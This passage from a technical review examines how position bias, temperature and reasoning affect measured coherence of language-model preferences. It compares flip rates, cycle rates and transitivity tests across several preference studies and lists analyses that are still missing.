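*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested how wording affects measured social bias, using 54 versions of the prompt. When models compared two options directly, reasoning made their biased preferences more stable across versions but also stronger. A researcher who looked only at stability would count this as an improvement.

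Temperature cannot change which option is more likely when the answer is a single letter, but it can when the model reasons first. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* points out that temperature then affects every token before the choice as well. Suppose a model's explanation can start with one of three words. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to "A", and the other two have 30% each and always lead to "B". At temperature 1 the model answers "B" 60% of the time. At temperature 0.25 it answers "A" 61% of the time, and at temperature 0 it always answers "A". The final token's probability after one explanation doesn't show this shift, so researchers need to sample many explanations even when they have access to the logits.

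Reasoning may also affect the best-known results of *Utility Engineering*, the exchange rates between lives. In the online discussion that followed the paper, Mazeika wrote that the team would soon add results showing that reasoning tokens bring these rates "much closer to 1". He suggested thinking of the results without and with reasoning as fast and slow values, similar to System 1 and System 2 in psychology. He gave no figures, and the appendices on robustness and sampling in the February 2025 version do not include the test.

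If the result holds, it could mean that models endorse equal treatment when they reason about the question. Reasoning could also lead them to read the question as a choice between two groups, as the replicator's reworded template did, which also moved the rates towards 1. Running both templates with and without reasoning would help separate these explanations. If reasoning works by changing how the model reads the question, it should make much less difference when the template already specifies who dies.

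## How large the artifacts are beside the coherence that studies report

Studies of order effects usually report a flip rate, while studies of coherence usually report a cycle rate. Subtracting one rate from the other is meaningless because they measure different things and have different chance levels. A model that chooses by coin flip has a flip rate of 50% and a cycle rate of 25%. A model that always picks the first option has a flip rate of 100%, but its cycle rate can be 25% or zero, depending on how the researcher orders the pairs.

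Most flips don't lead to a cycle either. Suppose a model at temperature 0 has fixed utilities and the same position premium on every pair, and a researcher asks about each pair once, with the two options in random order. If position decides only one of the three choices in a triad, no cycle is possible. If it decides two or all three, a cycle appears one time in four.

### Common scales

We can put both effects on one scale by expressing the premium in standard deviations of the options' utilities. The table shows what such a model would do if the utilities were evenly spread.

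| Premium, in standard deviations | Pairs that position decides | Answers that match the preference | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 97% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 94% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 87% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 49% | 75% | 8.9% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 66% | 16% |
| 3.5 or more | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Half of all pairs can flip while fewer than one triad in ten is cyclic. At small premiums, the cycle rate is roughly proportional to the square of the flip rate, so halving the premium halves the flips but removes about three-quarters of the cycles. Averaging over both orders brings the last column to zero in every row, including the bottom one, where every pair is a tie and no ranking is left.

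The portfolio experiments can be used to place real models on this scale. Buchanan and Foster model a portfolio's utility as its expected return minus a penalty for risk, and estimate how strongly each model's log-odds respond to that utility. In standard deviations of utility across all 170 portfolios, the premium between identical portfolios is about 0.2 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.2 for Qwen 3 14B, and almost 3 for Ministral 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. If the premium were that large on every pair, then by the calculation behind the table, position would decide about 11% of randomly drawn pairs for Gemma 2 and more than 95% for Ministral and Qwen 3 8B. But the premium depends on the kind of pair. When the seven open models chose between a higher return and a lower risk, position decided only 14% of pairs on average, so the premium between identical options does not reliably predict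 the size of the artifact on other pairs.

Another option is to fit the scale separately to each order, as *JEV versus LLMs* does, or with and without a correction for order, and see how much it changes. The size of the change depends partly on the study's design. Cai and colleagues took five order-sensitive judges and kept all but 5% of their comparisons in the same order. A pooled fit that ignored order then became markedly worse at predicting human votes, while fits with a position term stayed stable. Adding eight artificial judges that chose purely by position made the pooled fit even worse.

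### Two hundred films

Jee and Shaw chose 200 films, of which 40 were both critically acclaimed and commercially successful, 80 were only acclaimed, and 80 were only successful. Eight models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, made 20,000 comparisons per model at temperature 0. Every prompt listed its two films in random order. Early comparisons covered the whole set, and later ones concentrated on films with similar scores and on the top of the ranking.

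All eight models favoured acclaim over commercial success, choosing the acclaimed film in 65.6–87.8% of direct comparisons between the two groups of 80. Because the order was random, position bias could pull these shares toward 50% but couldn't create the preference. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 would get its share of 65.6%, the lowest of the eight, if position decided half the pairs and it chose the acclaimed film in 81% of the rest.

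Jee and Shaw measured coherence by checking every triad of films whose three pairs a model had compared. The cycle rates were 3.8–12.7%, as mentioned at the start, compared with 16.1–19.9% for a simulated Bradley–Terry chooser with the same utilities and comparisons, and 25% for coin flips.

The simulated rates are high because many of the films were closely matched. Suppose a chooser prefers *x* to *y* 70% of the time and *y* to *z* 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that it prefers *x* to *z* 84% of the time. If it answers each question once, the three answers form a cycle 15% of the time.

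Order effects probably raised the models' cycle rates, because a random order adds noise to close comparisons. If order caused all the cycles and each pair came up once, position would have to decide at least two of the three choices in 15% of triads for the most coherent model and 51% for the least coherent. The study reports no flip rate, so we can't tell how accurate these figures are. But the preferences were still coherent enough to keep cycles well below chance.

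The gap between the models and the simulation is harder to interpret, because the simulated chooser draws every answer at random, whereas a model at temperature 0 nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A model that always picked the film with the slightly higher value would produce no cycles, however close the values were. The comparison therefore shows, as Jee and Shaw conclude, that the models were less random than a Bradley–Terry chooser, but it doesn't show that one scale explains all the models' choices.

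### More than sampling error

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* seems to find the opposite. Chawla and colleagues found more inconsistency than a random utility model allows, while Jee and Shaw found less. The two studies test similar rules but compare the models with different baselines.

The film study collected about one answer per pair of films on average, while Chawla and colleagues sampled every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings. If the chooser in the 70% example answered each question 80 times, its majority choices would almost never form a cycle. A model that always gives the same answer to a given pair might still form cycles in 5% of such triads. That model would look unusually coherent compared with the 15% expected from single answers, but incoherent compared with the near-zero rate expected from 80. Both studies could be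 describing models like this.

Chawla and colleagues test strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that the outer pair in a triad must be at least as decisive as either inner pair. They measure how many percentage points each triad falls short of this rule and average the shortfall over all triads.

They then estimate how large the shortfall would be if the model had a single scale. They calculate each item's average win rate and fit a curve that converts the difference between two items' win rates into a choice probability. The curve can take any shape that never falls and gives 50% for items with equal win rates. Win rates only approximate utilities, and the approximation works best when the utilities are not too spread out. They then simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, each with as many comparisons as the real data. In the pooled data, the real shortfall was larger than the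 simulated one for nearly all of the 28 combinations of model and task.

They repeated the test within each combination of wording and order. The excess remained statistically significant every time, so pooling different prompts can't be the only cause. But fixing the order doesn't remove the premium. The same item of a pair then always comes first, and a constant premium can break the rule by itself. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the prompts always list them in the order *z*, *x*, *y*, and the premium is 0.8. The model chooses *x* over *y* 86% of the time and *y* over *z* 55% of the time, but *x* over *z* only 77% of the time.

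| Possible explanation | Can break the rule in pooled data | Can break it within one wording and order |
|---|---|---|
| The same premium on every pair | No | Yes |
| A premium that varies between pairs | Yes | Yes |
| A different scale for each wording | Yes | No |
| Several rankings within one wording | Yes | Yes |

A constant premium can't explain the pooled result, because averaging over both orders shrinks all the gaps without changing which is larger. But a constant premium combined with a different scale for each wording could produce both results, as could a premium that varies between pairs. Averaging the two orders within a single wording would rule out the first explanation. Chawla and colleagues describe a table of order-averaged choices but don't report the excess for that table.

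### One ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues propose that each language model uses several rankings. In their mixture model, the language model draws one of up to five rankings at random for each answer. It then either picks between the options with equal probability or makes a Bradley–Terry choice using that ranking's utilities. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle. If a third of the answers follow the ranking *x*, *y*, *z*, a third follow *y*, *z*, *x* and a third follow *z*, *x*, *y*, then *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, each two-thirds of the time.

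The number of rankings is an effective count based on their weights, so two rankings with equal weight count as 2 and two split 90% to 10% count as 1.4. The table shows this count next to the excess shortfall (the median over the eight combinations of wording and order, in percentage points) for two of the four tasks.

| Model | Moral dilemmas: excess | Moral dilemmas: rankings | City populations: excess | City populations: rankings |
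|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.9 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Some of the rankings are easy to interpret. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, the ranking with the most weight (59%) favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking, which resembles the larger of these two. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, so the difference between these rankings reflects confusion about a fact rather than different values.

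The mixture doesn't explain all the inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B breaks the rule on moral dilemmas by more than gpt-oss-20b does, yet the method finds one ranking in Gemma and almost four in gpt-oss. It finds only one ranking in nine of the 28 combinations, although the test rejected a single scale in all of them. Fixed quirks on particular pairs could explain such cases, because they would persist across any number of repeated samples without forming a second ranking.

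When the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture of rankings usually predicted them at least as well as a single scale did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and atomic half-lives. They were small or absent for jokes and city populations, even though the method found more than one ranking for jokes in five of the seven models and for populations in four. Extra rankings are weak evidence of several sets of values if they don't improve predictions.

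Position may also account for some of the extra rankings. The researchers fit the mixture model to choices pooled over both orders, without a position term. A position premium generally keeps such choices from fitting a single Bradley–Terry scale, and a mixture can use additional components to improve the fit. Adding a position term would show how many rankings remain.

### Seven versions of one outcome

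*Incoherent Values?*, by Ajayi and colleagues, tests whether preferences respond sensibly when an option improves. A model chooses between a fixed outcome and each of seven versions of another outcome. Its choices form a seven-point curve, which should never fall as the versions improve. With 100 sets of versions and 30 fixed outcomes, each model produced 3,000 curves.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, which differ in quality but not quantity. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 sets of seven versions, and the researchers kept the 100 that passed every test, including one that required GPT-5.5 to put the versions in the intended order. When the models under study compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The screening makes a high score likely, but it also makes unclear versions a poor explanation for failures elsewhere.

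On average, only 59.5% of the curves never fell. That average includes a base model (one without chat training) that has no direct-comparison score. Without that model, the average is 62.8%.

The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% exaggerates how much less consistent the models were across curves than in direct comparisons, because the first figure counts single comparisons and the second counts whole curves. A curve has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that 91.7% of steps did not fall. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which passed on 41.3% of curves, the equivalent is 86%.

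### Which falls position could cause

Because the study used temperature 0, a model's ten answers in one order are nearly always the same, so most points on a curve should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. A point at 50% usually means that the model chose by position. The size of a drop in the curve therefore indicates whether position could have caused it.

| Change as the option improves | Could position cause it? |
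|---|---|
| From 100% to 50% | Yes, if the premium is larger for the better version |
| From 50% to 0% | Yes, if the premium is smaller for the better version |
| From 100% to 0% | No |
| From 100% to 95% | Not by itself, since only one answer in 20 changed |

Suppose the original version's utility is 2 higher than a fixed outcome's, and the premium for the favoured position is 1. The original version then wins in both orders. If the better version's utility is 3 higher than the same outcome's but the premium is 4, whichever option is in the favoured position wins. The share of choices won then drops from 100% to 50%, even though the model values the better version more than the original. This could happen if the premium changes with the quality of the options, as it did in the experiments with colours and résumés.

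A fall from 100% to 0% is different because it requires the original version to win from both positions and the better version to lose from both. In the additive model, this can happen only if the utility gap changes sign, which means the model values the better version less in that comparison. The published scores don't separate these reversals from half-size falls, so we can't tell how much of the reported incoherence could be due to position.

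The strict criterion also rejects curves with even the smallest dips. If a model chose the same outcome against all seven versions, except that one answer in 100 changed at random, only 31% of its curves would never fall with 20 answers per point.

The base model, GLM-4.5 Base, may be a real example. A curve that moves in one direction explains 96% of the variation in its answers, the second-highest figure of all 16 configurations, and 87% of its curves show a statistically significant rise. Yet only 10.1% of them never fall. The researchers took its answers from token probabilities, which would make even a tiny dip count as a failure if they didn't round them. (Seven different numbers in random order would rise throughout only once in 5,040 times, so 10.1% is still far from random.)

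A model that ignored content entirely could also meet the criterion. If it always answered "A", it would score 50% at every point, so none of its curves would fall and all of them would pass. Position bias can therefore raise this measure of coherence as well as lower it. The direct comparisons between versions would reveal the problem, because such a model would be right only half the time.

### What reasoning changed

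Six models took the test, both with reasoning off and with it on. The table gives the share of curves that never fell and the share with a significant upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Significant rise, off | Significant rise, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
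| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

In five of the six models, reasoning reduced the number of curves with a fall, and the reduction was largest in the GPT-5.4 family. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, since GPT-5.4 nano with reasoning did better than the full GPT-5.4 without it. GPT-5.4 mini also did better than the full model, both with and without reasoning, which doesn't fit the claim in *Utility Engineering* that coherence grows with capability.

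But significant rises became less common in all six models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves, which pass as long as they don't dip. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, at least 22% of the curves never fell but showed no significant rise. A flat curve can be reasonable, because even the best version of a minor benefit should lose to a major one. It just doesn't show that the model's choices respond to the improvement. (The trend test also treats the 20 answers at each point as independent, which near-identical answers at temperature 0 are not, so all the figures for significant rises are probably too high.)

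A different test shows that the choices contain a real signal. The researchers used the position of each version in its set to predict choices in held-out pairs. They then compared answers in which the model chose the version with answers in which it didn't. The predictions gave the first kind a higher probability 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the versions, and 95% of the combinations of model and set passed a significance test.

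The results also varied by subject. Averaged over the models without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. But the religion category contains only one set of versions and the personal freedom category only three, so these differences may come from the particular outcomes used.

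### Does averaging create the coherence?

There is some support for the idea that averaging produces the low cycle rates in preference studies. When position decides a pair, averaging turns two contradictory answers into a tie, and a tie can't be part of a strict cycle. In the first table of this section, averaging reduces the share of cyclic triads from 8.9% to zero for a model with a premium of one standard deviation. A study that reported only the averaged figure would not show that position decided half the pairs.

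Averaging the two orders of each pair can make a ranking look cleaner and more complete than the answers behind it, but it can't produce a ranking if the choices don't depend on the content, because every pair then ties. The film study didn't average the two orders, and its cycle rates were still well below chance. In *JEV versus LLMs*, each order separately produced almost the same scale.

The portfolio study provides the best evidence that coherence survives correction. After Buchanan and Foster subtracted the premium, GPT-4o's choices contained no cycles, even though it had almost always given the same letter when the two portfolios were identical. These results are compatible because identical portfolios have a utility gap of zero, so the premium alone determines the answer. If three portfolios have utilities of 0, 4 and 8 and the premium is 5, a model offered two copies of one portfolio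 answers "A" 99.3% of the time at temperature 1. But the half-differences still recover gaps of 4, 4 and 8, which are consistent because the two smaller gaps add up to the largest.

Their transitivity index counts only cases in which a model chose A over B and B over C, so a model that then chose between A and C by coin flip would score 0.5. Even the lowest score among the twelve models, 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, is well above that.

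This kind of coherence is found in the corrected log-odds, which users never see. In the example with a premium of 5, a user who asks once at temperature 0 gets whichever of two neighbouring portfolios comes first. The corrected gaps are the right evidence for what values a model has learned, but judging whether it will choose consistently in use also requires the flip rate on realistic pairs.

The corrected preferences are also more consistent in which option the models prefer than in how strongly they prefer it. The same models that almost never produced cycles changed the odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one appeared. The violations that Chawla and colleagues report also concern how decisive a choice is, and many can occur without a cycle. A study can therefore support a ranking of outcomes without supporting the distances between them, and exchange rates depend on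 those distances.

Removing the average bias may not be enough even for the ranking. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) studied models that reorder lists of recommendations. Making each position equally likely to supply the top results did not necessarily make the models' pairwise preferences stable or free of contradictions. Biases in opposite directions can cancel in the average while still changing individual choices. These lists are longer than those in a preference study, and longer lists usually have higher flip rates, so the problem may be smaller for pairs.

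### Comparisons that are still missing

No one seems to have published the most direct comparisons between order effects and coherence. Several would need only new calculations on answers that researchers have already collected:

- **Cycle rates for each order in *Utility Engineering*.** Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders. Fitting each order separately, and reporting the share of ties, would show how much of the cycle rate below 1% depends on pooling.
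- **The premium beside the spread of utilities.** Dividing one by the other for the same 500 outcomes would show how many pairs position could decide. The estimates above cover only investment portfolios and five open models.
- **Flips and cycles in the same film data.** If Jee and Shaw recorded the order of each prompt, they could fit a position term and count how many cycles involve pairs that it says position decided.
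- **Strong stochastic transitivity without the premium.** Chawla and colleagues could run their test on order-averaged choices within a single wording, and add a position term to the mixture model.
- **Falls by size.** Ajayi and colleagues could separate the falls from 100% to 50% from those from 100% to 0%. They define a test for statistically significant reversals but give no results for it.

For judging tasks, Cai and colleagues have collected more than 410,000 judgments by 21 models in both orders. That would be enough data to compare flip rates and cycle rates model by model. A preference study of similar size would also need to repeat some prompts to separate flips caused by order from those caused by random sampling.
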